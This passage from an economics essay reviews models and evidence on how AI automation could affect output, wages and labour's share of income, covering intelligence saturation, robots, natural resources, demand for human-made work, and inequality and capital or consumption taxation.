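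The ceiling depends heavily on σ. The table gives output relative to its original level.

| σ between the sectors | Ten times the intelligence | A thousand times | Unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 9.9 | 135 |

Nobody has measured this σ. Kording and Marinescu take a value of 0.6 from Oberfield and Raval's estimates for capital and labour in US factories, because they see capital as similar to the physical input and labour as similar to the intelligent one. The analogy is loose, because factory workers also do physical work such as lifting, carrying and assembling.

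They also cite evidence that intelligence has had diminishing returns in the past. Computers and communications equipment added at most one percentage point a year to growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. Among the very highest earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises. Two future Nobel laureates had IQ scores too low to be included in a famous study of gifted children. None of this is strong evidence about AI. Computers could not do most of the thinking that firms needed, so their limited effect may reflect too little intelligence rather than too much. The studies of individuals measure how well clever people compete with others, not what an economy could do with millions of them.

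### Why wages could rise and then fall

As AI takes over intelligence tasks, people move to physical work. This has two opposing effects on wages. Cheap intelligence makes physical work more valuable, for example when AI handles a restaurant's marketing and purchasing and the cooks can serve more customers. But more people then share the same kitchens, vehicles and tools, so each adds less. With Kording and Marinescu's baseline values, the wage is proportional to

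(output / workers in physical jobs)^(1/σ)

It therefore rises as long as output grows by a larger percentage than the physical workforce. The table shows the results of their equations if the stocks of AI and physical capital stay fixed while automation spreads. Output and wages are relative to their levels before automation.

| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Wage | Labour share |
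|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 1 | 1 | 86% |
| 25% | 56% | 3.7 | 1.33 | 31% |
| 50% | 71% | 4.6 | 1.31 | 24% |
| 75% | 84% | 5.3 | 1.24 | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 5.8 | 1.07 | 16% |

In the baseline, wages peak when AI does about 30 percent of intelligence tasks, then lose most of their gain. This pattern is a possibility rather than a forecast, since Kording and Marinescu chose two of the baseline values, including τ, to illustrate it. If τ is 0.35 instead of 0.2, wages rise throughout. The same happens if automation takes five years and AI capital doubles every six months, or even every two years. In both cases wages eventually level off because physical output becomes the limit.

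If the elasticity of substitution between the sectors is 1.33 instead, and AI capital doubles every two years, wages fall before automation is complete but can then grow forever. Kording and Marinescu find that easier substitution between the sectors raises output but makes wages more likely to fall during the transition. For example, customers' willingness to accept a video lesson in place of a teacher raises output but can lower the teacher's pay.

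The result also depends on intelligence's share of income before automation, which is about three quarters in their baseline and 42 percent in the hypothetical economy above. Suppose that in the hypothetical economy AI becomes unlimited, all the displaced workers move to physical jobs, and σ is 0.6 within the physical sector too. Output then rises from 100 to 300, but workers' total pay falls from 60 to about 50.

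The remaining 250 goes to the owners of physical capital, who used to earn 40. The owners of AI earn almost nothing, because intelligence has become so plentiful that its price is close to zero. A falling labour share would therefore not necessarily enrich AI companies.

Returns that high would give people a strong reason to build more equipment. If physical capital doubled, workers' pay would rise from 50 to about 126. US capital grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, a rate that doubles it in about 21 years. A rush of investment would shorten that time, but US manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average to complete.

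### How intelligence could raise the ceiling

The idea that something other than intelligence will hold production back is not confined to sceptics. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes that economists study the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much extra intelligence helps with a given task and how soon. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists five things that could limit intelligence in the same way:

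- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and hardware gets built at their own pace
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have more theories than measurements to test them
- chaotic systems, which nobody can predict far ahead
- human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- physical laws, such as the minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit.

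Amodei expects these limits to be tight at first and to loosen later, except for physical laws, which are absolute. A biologist who has to wait for animal experiments might invent a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish, and physicists who lack data might design a better particle accelerator.

This objection challenges Kording and Marinescu's assumption that the productivity of physical equipment and workers stays constant. In their model, the ceiling on output is proportional to physical output. If research made physical production 3 percent more productive every year, the ceiling would rise by 3 percent a year and double in about 23 years. Saturation therefore limits what intelligence can do with today's physical technology, but it does not by itself stop growth.

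It is uncertain how much AI could speed up such research. Amodei thinks it could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, because a small number of people make most of them and many could have come earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Examples like this are easier to find in hindsight than in advance, and they are weak evidence about discoveries that need years of trials. Kording and Marinescu cite work showing that research productivity falls by 8 to 10 percent a year across many fields, so much of any extra effort would only offset that decline.

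Companies could also get more out of their existing equipment by using better methods. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, gives the example of Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. Its skill consists of many small techniques spread among its employees, and no one person could write them all down. If workers at other companies wore cameras and sensors, AI could find such techniques, suggest improvements and test them quickly. Weaker firms could then catch up with the best ones without buying much new equipment.

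Smith wrote this in reply to the argument that intelligence has an upper limit. The AI researcher François Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less once the ball is nearly a sphere. Smith accepts that this may be true but replies that AI can still be copied and can handle far more data than people can. His reply works better against Chollet than against Kording and Marinescu, because even a thousand competent managers cannot get more out of a furnace than its design allows, although they might design a better one.

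### Robots

In Kording and Marinescu's model, everyone who leaves an office job finds physical work, because machines cannot profitably do it. They defend this assumption by comparing the prices of robots and AI. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, after adjusting for inflation, and the decline is slowing. By contrast, the price of having AI do a given task has been halving roughly every six months.

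A reader of Kording's *Intelligence saturation*, a blog post about the model, objected in a comment that a lack of intelligence may be holding robots back. If so, better AI would quickly make robots useful, and physical jobs would offer workers little protection from automation. The price of a robot body would then be a poor guide to the cost of robot labour. A $20,000 robot that can only weld is an expensive replacement for a plumber, but the same robot might be cheap if new software let it do several jobs. Smith adds that better batteries make robots easier to power, and that a data centre can control a small robot remotely, so the robot does not have to carry the computer.

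Robots let AI replace workers in the physical sector, but they are themselves physical capital, which takes metal to build and electricity to run. If robots count as extra workers, as in Hanson's model, a fixed human workforce no longer limits physical output. Intelligence still cannot replace equipment, and the σ between them can still be 0.6. But the shortage of equipment becomes temporary, because an automated economy can make more of it. In the input-output estimate, such an economy could double all its capital in about 14 months. Saturation would then slow growth at each moment without preventing labour's share from falling.

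Kording and Marinescu reply that their model would still hold if robots spread. They would rename the physical sector the "human domain" and limit it to tasks that machines cannot do cheaply or that regulation reserves for people. The equations would stay the same, but the ceiling on output would be much higher. If the human domain earned only 5 percent of income, unlimited output from the machines could raise total output about 89-fold at σ = 0.6, compared with 2.3-fold in the earlier example. Kording and Marinescu think machines are unlikely to replace all labour, because complex robots are expensive and regulation could add to the cost. Their evidence on prices supports a delay better than a permanent limit.

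### Land and natural resources

An economy that can build its own robots still cannot make more land, sunlight or ore. Eden and Kuruc (2024) estimate in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* that natural resources account for less than 5 percent of world income, and about 3 percent in recent years. They count fuels and minerals in the ground, timber, cropland and pasture. This share has had no clear trend since 1970, although the world's population doubled and its stock of capital grew even faster.

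Natural resource use grew more slowly than labour and capital over this period. If resources were a strong gross complement to the other inputs, their growing scarcity should have raised their share of income. Eden and Kuruc infer that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between resources and the other inputs is close to 1, which would keep the share constant.

Capital-driven growth would test this far beyond past experience. In the table, natural resources are assumed to start with 5 percent of income and remain fixed in supply, while all other inputs multiply and technology stays the same.

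| σ between resources and other inputs | Share of resources after tenfold growth of other inputs | After hundredfold growth | After thousandfold growth | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 84% | 98% | 20 times |
| 0.8 | 9% | 14% | 23% | 160,000 times |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | no limit |

At a doubling time of 14 months, tenfold growth would take less than four years. How soon resources became a serious limit would therefore depend on σ, which economists know only from much smaller changes. Eden and Kuruc limit their conclusion to population sizes near those of the past.

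The steady resource share, like the steady labour share, has another possible explanation. Resources could be gross complements, with their share holding steady because inventors made them more productive fast enough to offset their scarcity. Eden and Kuruc cite John Hassler and colleagues, who find that this fits the record for fossil fuels. An automated economy would then need research to keep saving resources as quickly as it built machines. AI could help with that research, and rising resource prices would make it more profitable.

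Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to stay low for a long time, but presumably to approach 100 percent once technology has matured and solar panels and robot factories fill the world. The income would then go to landowners rather than machine owners, because people can build more machines but can't make more land. When a robot earns more than it costs to build and run, investors build another, and competition pushes down what each robot earns.

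For example, suppose an economy without labour has an output of 100, of which machines earn 95 and resources earn 5, and σ between machines and resources is 0.5. If the number of machines grows tenfold, machines earn 452 in total and resources earn 238. If it grows a hundredfold, machines earn 268 in total and resources earn 1,412. Each machine would then earn less than 3 percent of what it earned at the start, so investors would probably stop adding machines before that point. Albrecht likewise names land as a reason capital might stop accumulating.

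Labour's share is zero throughout this example. Statistics that divide income only between labour and capital would therefore show a capital share of 100 percent, whether the income went to machine owners or landowners. Rognlie's finding that housing accounted for much of the rise in capital's share is a smaller case of the same problem.

The gains would not necessarily go to today's landlords. Eden and Kuruc's estimate leaves out urban land, and including it would make the share much higher. But Trammell and Patel point out that urban land is valuable mainly because it is near other people, and they expect that advantage to matter less in an automated economy. A robot factory could go almost anywhere with energy and materials. More than 400 acres of pasture in Montana now cost about as much as the median American house, but that land could become far more valuable if owners of solar panels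 and factories began to compete for space.

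## Whether demand for human work can hold up the labour share

People, like land, would stay in limited supply in an automated economy. This would support labour's share of income if customers wanted something from a person that no machine could supply. Computers have long been better than people at chess, for example, but audiences still spend more to watch people play.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, calls goods human-intrinsic if part of their value lies in a person having made or delivered them. If no amount of compute can replace the human contribution to these goods, contrary to Restrepo's assumption, labour could stay scarce even after machines can do everything else.

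### How a mild preference can dominate spending

Trammell uses an example with two goods: K, which machines produce, and L, which is human work. A person's satisfaction, or utility, is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where e is about 2.72. Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of utility and human work only 1, so people could live well without any human work. The first small amount of machine goods is also worth ten times as much as the first small amount of human work.

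Consumers shift their spending until the last dollar adds as much utility whichever good they buy. Prices are therefore proportional to marginal utilities, which are 10e^(−K) for machine goods and e^(−L) for human work. Multiplying each by its quantity gives

capital share / labour share = 10K × e^(−K) / (L × e^(−L))

The table shows what happens if each person has one unit of human work, whose marginal utility stays at 0.37, while machine goods multiply.

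| Machine goods per person | Marginal utility of machine goods | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 52% |
| 8 | 0.0034 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 99% |

In the last row, people would lose only 6 percent of their utility if all human work disappeared, yet they spend 99 percent of their income on it, because they already have so many machine goods that one more is worth almost nothing. Once K is above 1, the value of each unit falls by a larger factor than the quantity grows, so total spending on machine goods shrinks. The same eventually happens with any utility function in which the utility from machine goods has diminishing returns and an upper limit. If that utility were logarithmic, each doubling of machine goods would halve their marginal utility, and the shares would stay constant.

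Labour and capital are thus gross complements in consumption, even though machines can do any job. The Baumol regime could therefore come from people's tastes rather than from tasks that machines cannot do.

Human work is also a luxury in this example, meaning that people spend a larger share of their budget on it as they get richer. When K is 5, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys no human work. Someone with the average budget spends 52 percent of it on human work, and someone with ten times the average spends 81 percent.

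Most growth models rule out by assumption the possibility that demand for human work could hold up the labour share. They have a single output good, which people can either consume or turn into capital at a fixed rate. Labour can then keep a high share only if it is needed to produce everything, including robots. Trammell finds it much less plausible that making robots will always require people than that audiences will always want human performers. He suggests giving capital and consumption separate production functions. Robots could then build robots without people, while consumers still wanted human work. In such a model, a shortage of workers in robot factories would slow the rise in labour's share, because machine-made goods would take longer to become abundant and cheap.

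Standard models also assume that people divide their budgets in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor, which economists call homothetic tastes. This assumption lets economists combine different goods into one quantity called consumption, but it rules out luxuries, which take up a larger share of people's budgets as they get richer.

### Imas's relational sector

Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues in *What will be scarce?* that this kind of demand could support a large part of the economy. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services in which the human element is part of the value. The sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and the arts. Such work already employs nearly 50 million people in the United States.

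As AI makes other goods cheaper, people's real incomes rise, and Imas expects them to spend more of the gain on relational services. The precedent is farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today, because people can only eat so much and spent their growing incomes on other things. Imas relies on a model of this process by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2015), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*. By his account, they attribute more than 75 percent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

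The spending of rich households fits this argument. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, found more generally that higher-income households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services.

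A service can be labour-intensive without being human-intrinsic. A rich family may hire a cleaner because it values having a person in the house, or because no robot can yet clean a bathroom. Only the first reason would sustain demand for human cleaners under full automation, and data on current spending cannot be used to separate the two.

In an interview with Patel, Imas objected to using ballet dancers as the typical example of relational jobs. He expects most of these jobs to be ordinary ones in which machines do nearly all the tasks and a person does the one that customers want a person to do. A doctor might leave the paperwork and diagnosis to AI but still explain the result to the patient and offer support.

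Such jobs could survive in much smaller numbers. If talking to patients takes up a tenth of doctors' time and AI takes over the rest, each doctor can see ten times as many patients. Hospitals would then need as many doctors as before only if patients wanted ten times as much time talking to them, through more or longer visits. Lower prices would encourage this, but how much depends on the elasticity of demand.

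Imas also describes how Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. But its chief executive credited ceramic cups and better seats as well as handwritten notes, so the case is only weak evidence of demand for human contact.

### Experiments on paying for human work

Imas thinks that demand for relational goods is hard to satisfy because people want what others want, and want it more when others can't have it. He and Kristof Madarasz tested this and found that people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off.

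A later experiment, with Graelin Mandel, compared human and AI art. People bid real money for physical art prints, under rules that rewarded them for bidding what a print was worth to them. Each bidder learned whether a person or AI had made the print, and whether it was the only copy or one of 500. Each saw only one version, so nobody could compare the human and AI prints directly. According to Imas, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent, but that of an AI-made print by only 21 percent.

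For example, if prints by people and by AI both sold for $50 when there were many copies, a unique print would sell for $72 if a person had made it and $60.50 if AI had. Imas went further in the interview with Patel, saying that the number of copies made no difference to the value of AI prints. Even the smaller gap in the experiment suggests that people see AI's work as easy to reproduce, whatever the seller says about the number of copies. But the experiment measured the value of owning a unique object. Patients may want a human nurse for different reasons, so the result does not show how much they would pay for one.

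Surveys often find a preference for human work too. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by people than for work made by AI. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) reports research in which listeners enjoyed or even preferred AI music, but changed their minds when they learned that AI had made it.

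The preference for human work sometimes disappears when people have to give up money or effort for it. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story and told some of them that a person had written it and others that AI had. Those told it was by AI rated it lower, but they were willing to give up as much money and effort to finish it as those told it was by a person.

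The largest test used computer games. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, recruited 1,025 people for three studies. Some participants designed simple games by instructing an AI coding agent. Other games were designed by an AI system on its own and built by the same agent. Buyers in the first study were willing to pay an average of 37 cents for a game designed by a person and 47 cents for one designed by AI. The AI-designed games also sold for more than those designed by professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators.

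Across the studies, AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know who had designed each game and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. Before seeing what AI could do, amateur designers had predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more.

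This is good evidence against a general premium for products that a person helped design. It is much weaker evidence about the jobs Imas discusses, because buyers played each game for about a minute and never met the designer. AI had also written the code for every game, so no game was fully human-made. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that customers who know a producer personally might care more. If so, the premium would be largest for teachers and therapists and smallest for anonymous design work.

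### Other claims on income

Trammell expects demand for human-intrinsic goods to slow the fall in labour's share but not to prevent it. He gives several reasons, some stronger than others.

One reason is that other things besides labour would be scarce, including natural resources, unspoiled beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets and goods under patent. Mining alone produces 1.2 percent of US output, whereas wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent. If machine goods became worthless and only mining output and this labour kept their value, labour would get at most a third of income. That would keep labour's share from approaching 100 percent without driving it to zero.

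Machines can also be used in contests such as lawsuits, wars and advertising campaigns, where the outcome depends on how much each side has relative to its rivals. Suppose two companies are fighting over $1 million in court, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the AI agents working on the case. One more agent is worth about $2,500 to either company when each has 100, and about $250 when each has 1,000. If the price of an agent equals the value of adding one more, total spending is about $500,000 in both cases, so the number of agents can grow tenfold without reducing their share of income.

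Other contests would turn out differently. If the evidence decides a legal case once both sides have prepared thoroughly, extra agents are useless and spending on them falls. But if the larger army nearly always wins, an extra unit of force stays just as valuable when both armies grow, and the military share of income can keep rising. Only contests of this last kind would drive labour's share towards zero, and only if having people on one's side gave no advantage.

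Some people may also have wants that are never satisfied. Trammell gives the example of a philanthropist who wants to create as many happy beings as possible and could turn capital into happy artificial minds. Such a person would value the billionth unit of capital as much as the first. Other people might want ever more years of life, or changes to their brains that let them experience more.

A few people like this could matter a great deal because they would save more than everyone else. If two people start with equal wealth and one person's grows by 8 percent a year and the other's by 5 percent, the first owns about 94 percent of their combined wealth after a century. The economy's capital share would then depend mostly on what that person wanted. Some rich people also compete for status by owning things such as sports teams or space companies, which requires little human service.

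In the interview with Patel, Imas replied that the great industrialists of the past gave their money to libraries and other causes, and that most people want admiration more than wealth for its own sake. Trammell answered that the industrialists' fortunes shrank because heirs squandered or foundations spent them, which might not happen if the owners lived much longer. Imas had no reply to the argument that a few exceptional people could eventually own most of the capital.

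High saving would limit labour's share of income even if consumers spent their entire budgets on human work. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation, households saved 56 percent of output. If robots made all the new capital, workers could then receive at most 44 percent of income. Imas points out that people would probably save less than 56 percent if they already had more machine-made goods than they could use.

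### Competition for time

Human services also take up customers' time, which stays scarce however rich they become. To show how this could matter, Trammell changes the utility function to

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Here L is the fraction of their time that people spend on human-intrinsic goods, and N is the quality of machine-made experiences. Someone who spends all their time on human company or performances gets a utility of 1, while someone who spends it all on machine-made experiences gets N(1 − e^(−K)). When N is 2, machine-made experiences give more utility once K exceeds 0.7. People would then refuse human performances even if they were free, so wages for that work and its share of income would both fall to zero.

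People already make such choices. They spend more in total on films than on live theatre, although a theatre ticket often costs more. Passengers who prefer a driverless taxi would not choose a car with a driver just because the ride was free. Limited appetite and space at home have the same effect as limited time, since a meal cooked by a person replaces one that might be tastier and healthier.

This argument is strong for entertainment but weaker for jobs in which people and machines work together. A patient can get a diagnosis from AI and comfort from a doctor in the same appointment, so they can choose human care without giving up the better machine. Technology can also improve human-intrinsic goods, as sound equipment has improved concerts. Trammell accepts this but expects robot performances to improve at least as much.

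### New goods and the Mongolian singer

Trammell's most important reason is that machines will make new kinds of goods as well as more of the existing ones. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, when people there consumed horses, cheese, yurts and songs, and only humans could sing the songs. The economist could have reasoned that production of horses, cheese and yurts would become more efficient until everyone had enough. Songs would still take as much labour as ever, so people would eventually spend nearly all their income on singing.

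A thousand years later, they still spend almost none of it on singing. According to Trammell, this is mainly because inventors created goods, such as cars and smartphones, that no number of horses could replace. People never reached the point where another song was worth more to them than anything else they could buy.

To include new goods in his first example, he writes

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

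where N now rises as inventors add new kinds of goods. Suppose that N is 1, K is 5 and L is 1, which gives labour 92 percent of income. If K grows a hundredfold and N stays the same, labour's share approaches 100 percent. If N also grows a hundredfold, labour's share falls to 10 percent, because people have new uses for all the extra capital.

New goods can stop labour's share from rising only if they arrive quickly and absorb more capital. When capital (K) grows a hundredfold, the number of goods (N) has to grow at least 52-fold. If the new goods gave people more pleasure but everyone still stopped wanting more after the same quantity, labour's share would rise towards 100 percent, as in the original example.

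Trammell thinks that intelligent machines could invent new goods fast enough to shrink the share of spending that goes to human work, and gives Coca-Cola as a small-scale precedent. Coca-Cola Original's share of US soft drink sales has fallen from more than 50 percent in 1940 to less than 20 percent today because other companies kept introducing new drinks. This happened even though many people love the original and its maker can limit the supply to whatever quantity earns the most profit, which workers as a group cannot do.

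In the interview with Patel, Imas agreed that labour's share could go to zero if the variety of machine-made goods grew fast enough and the variety of human services did not. But he rejects singers as a measure of demand for human work, since the human sector is already large if it includes medicine, education and hospitality, where people may partly value having a human provide the service. Imas also argues that craftsmen lost their customers to factories because most people were too poor to pay extra for handmade goods. Once basic goods are cheap enough, demand for the human element could recover.

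The history of singers and nurses cannot settle whether demand for human work can hold up the labour share. Singers are too narrow a group to represent human services as a whole. Nurses and teachers are far more numerous, but for most of history no machine could do their work, so their growing numbers do not show that people prefer them to a capable machine.

Richer households in the United States favour labour-intensive goods, but labour's share of income has still fallen as the country has grown richer. Hubmer found that technology lowered the share by more than rising incomes raised it. Trammell takes this as evidence that new uses for capital can outweigh a taste for human work. But the role of new products is Trammell's interpretation, since Hubmer's model has a fixed list of 362 goods.

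### What would decide between them

The two predictions are closer than they first appear. Imas claims only that labour's share will remain substantial, not that it will rise or stay at its present level. Trammell allows that the share could settle at a low level, such as 5 percent, or that a few star entertainers could earn most of it.

A large relational sector would also pay much of its revenue to capital. A café needs premises, furniture and coffee as well as a barista. If workers receive half of what customers spend on relational services, those services have to account for 40 percent of all spending, including investment, to give labour 20 percent of income.

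Imas is right only if customers will pay a good deal extra for a person in many everyday services, and keep doing so when machines are better in every other way. He admits that people might come to think an AI therapist is better than a human one. He suggests that evolution could preserve the preference for humans, since people who seek human company are more likely to find partners and have children. But habits can change within a generation, much faster than evolution works. Laws that require a human judge or a licensed lawyer could protect some jobs, though Trammell expects such rules to be temporary.

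Trammell's prediction holds only if people, or at least those who own most of the wealth, keep finding uses for machines that they value more than additional human work. New goods, contests or unlimited wants could each provide such uses. At least one of his arguments must therefore apply to a very large part of the economy, but they don't all have to be right.

Imas told Patel that the data needed to test the relational argument do not exist. He proposes conjoint studies, where people choose between versions of a service that vary in price and in the tasks done by a person. One version of a medical appointment might be fully automated, while another might have a doctor deliver the diagnosis. Researchers could then estimate how much people value the human task and how quickly demand for it falls as its price rises. Heinrich et al. (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered a related experiment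 for June and July 2026. It auctions artworks and mugs with poems on them, and only some bidders learn whether a person or AI created the art or poem. Real payments matter in such studies because people often say they prefer human work but do not pay more for it.

Even good estimates would describe only the goods that exist now. As Patel pointed out in the interview, nobody can measure demand for a drug that AI has not yet invented. Trammell wrote in a comment on Imas's essay that comparing rich and poor households has the same weakness. Medieval nobles also spent a larger share of their income on human services than peasants did, but that did not predict what people would buy once they were all much richer. A better test would track how the same kinds of households divide their money and hours between human services and new machine-made goods as their incomes rise and the machines improve.

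## What a high capital share would mean for inequality and taxation

Capital's share of income affects inequality because people differ far more in the capital they own than in the work they can do. Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel report US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for stock in listed companies. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of that stock, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the poorer half own 1 percent.

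Concentrated ownership of capital adds more to income inequality when capital earns a larger share of income. Suppose the richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of all capital, as they do of listed stock, and earn 30 percent of wages. Raising the capital share from 40 to 80 percent would then raise their share of all income from 55 to 80 percent.

Capital as a whole is less concentrated than stocks because it includes houses. If every kind of capital gained equally from automation, the US income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share approached 100 percent. The highest Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect an even larger rise, because an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or energy, and real estate is about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans.

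### Why the gap could keep growing

Trammell and Patel also argue that inequality would keep rising after full automation. The rich tend to save more of their income than the poor and to earn higher returns. In the past, capital accumulation limited itself because extra capital lowered returns and raised wages, which are most people's main income. This effect would weaken if capital and labour became gross substitutes, and disappear if production no longer needed labour.

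For example, two families start with equal fortunes, and one saves half of its investment income while the other saves a quarter. If capital earns 10 percent a year, the family that saves more is 3.3 times as rich as the other after 50 years. If accumulation has pushed the return down to 2 percent, that family is only 1.3 times as rich.

Attitudes to risk would also affect who ends up owning wealth. If a bet triples the stake half the time and loses it otherwise, the average gain is 50 percent a round, but anyone who stakes everything each time soon goes broke. Someone who stakes a quarter of their wealth each time typically gains about 6 percent a round. This is the Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth. Trammell and Patel conclude that the richest and most patient people who invest in roughly this way would eventually own almost everything.

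Small investors also can't buy into many of the fastest-growing companies. Private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today, which Trammell and Patel attribute mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. According to Marketplace's *Why have IPOs gotten so huge?* (2026), the United States has about half as many listed companies as in the late 1990s. Amazon was less than three years old when it first sold stock to the public in 1997, while the rocket company SpaceX was over 24 when it did so in June 2026. Late listings let ordinary investors in only after much of the growth has taken place. AI could narrow this gap in access by making private firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

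Inheritance would matter more as wages became a smaller part of income. Young people now build up capital by saving from their pay. Without wages to save, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents passed on, and a family that spent its fortune could not earn it back. If AI systems owned by existing investors replaced human entrepreneurs, new entrepreneurs would also no longer displace old fortunes.

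Poor countries could lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. They have grown faster than rich countries on average for about 75 years, because imported machines and methods make their underused workers much more productive. If machines don't need workers, a country's relative income stays roughly in proportion to the capital it starts with. Oil has helped Gulf states attract data centres, but natural resources earn only a small share of world income, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. Catch-up growth could still continue for some time where wages are very low, because a robot has to cost less than the worker it replaces.

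### Who pays a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a high, progressive tax on capital or the income from it. They accept that the tax would discourage saving, which does more damage when growth comes from capital. In the earlier example of an economy that grows by 3.3 percent a year through capital alone, a drop in the saving rate from 25 to 20 percent would halve growth. They would tax large inheritances most heavily, because about half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they had planned for.

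They also want countries to coordinate on taxes, because owners of capital can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment into the other. The low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years if the return is 5 percent, but after only seven months if it is 100 percent. Governments have put pressure on tax havens before, but this would be hard to do to a haven whose automated economy had outgrown all the others.

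Albrecht objects that taxing capital lowers wages as long as production still needs labour. People save only if the return after tax is high enough to compensate them for delaying spending. If a tax pushes the return below that level, they save less until capital is scarce enough for firms to pay a higher return before tax. Owners then earn the same return as before on each dollar, while workers have fewer machines to work with and so earn less. An international agreement could stop capital from moving abroad, but it would not prevent this fall in saving.

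The table applies this argument to a hypothetical economy with an output of 100. A tax raises the price firms pay to use capital by 10 percent, and savers still require the return they earned before the tax.

| Elasticity (σ) and initial capital share | Change in capital stock | Output | Workers' pay before and after | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, 40% | −8% | 97 | 60 → 56.2 | 3.7 |
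| σ = 1, 40% | −15% | 94 | 60 → 56.3 | 3.4 |
| σ = 2, 40% | −27% | 89 | 60 → 56.6 | 2.9 |
| σ = 2, 80% | −56% | 54 | 20 → 14.7 | 3.6 |

In every row workers lose more than the tax raises, so they would be worse off as a group even if they received all the revenue. In these examples, easier substitution (a higher σ) makes capital and output shrink more but hardly changes the loss of pay. The starting capital share matters much more. Pay falls by 6 percent when capital starts with 40 percent of income and by 27 percent when it starts with 80 percent. Albrecht's conclusion that easier substitution makes workers' loss larger therefore holds indirectly, because easy substitution would allow capital's share to reach 80 percent.

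The result also depends on how strongly saving responds to returns. If people saved the same amount whatever the return, the tax would not change the capital stock or wages, and owners of capital would pay all of it. Albrecht treats a fully responsive supply of capital as a reasonable long-run benchmark but admits it could be wrong.

The two sides also assume different economies. Albrecht's argument applies to a transition in which capital might earn 60 or 80 percent of income but workers and machines still depend on each other. Trammell and Patel assume that production no longer depends on labour. Technology then determines the pre-tax return, so owners cannot raise it by saving less, and there are few wages left to reduce. A capital tax still slows growth, so people who live on the proceeds get more now but less later. Albrecht thinks the tax would fail in that economy too, but the argument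 about wages does not show this and is a better argument against introducing the tax too early.

The case for taxing AI may differ from the case for taxing capital in general. *Redistributive Policies* cites a model from *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), in which people still work when a tax on AI becomes worthwhile. This happens once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones.

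In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi points out that Albrecht seems to be judging the tax by workers' living standards, whereas Trammell and Patel want to reduce inequality. Zvi argues that in an economy as rich as the one Trammell and Patel imagine, a very small tax could make everyone prosperous but would do little to stop a few people from owning almost everything.

### Taxing consumption instead

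Governments would need new sources of revenue if labour's share fell a long way. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on labour can raise as a fraction of output:

greatest revenue / output = s/(1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share and ε is the percentage by which people cut their working hours when their after-tax pay falls by 1 percent. If ε is 0.5, the maximum revenue is 46 percent of output when labour earns 60 percent of income, but only 18 percent when labour earns 20 percent. US taxes of all kinds now raise about 25 percent of output.

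Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax as long as people remain the main consumers. If the rate never changes, savers pay the same rate whether they spend now or later, so the tax gives them no reason to save less. It also taxes existing fortunes when their owners spend them. Matching current US revenue would require a rate of about 37.5 percent on top of prices. Korinek and Lockwood would tax ordinary returns on capital only if evasion or other practical problems kept the consumption tax too low.

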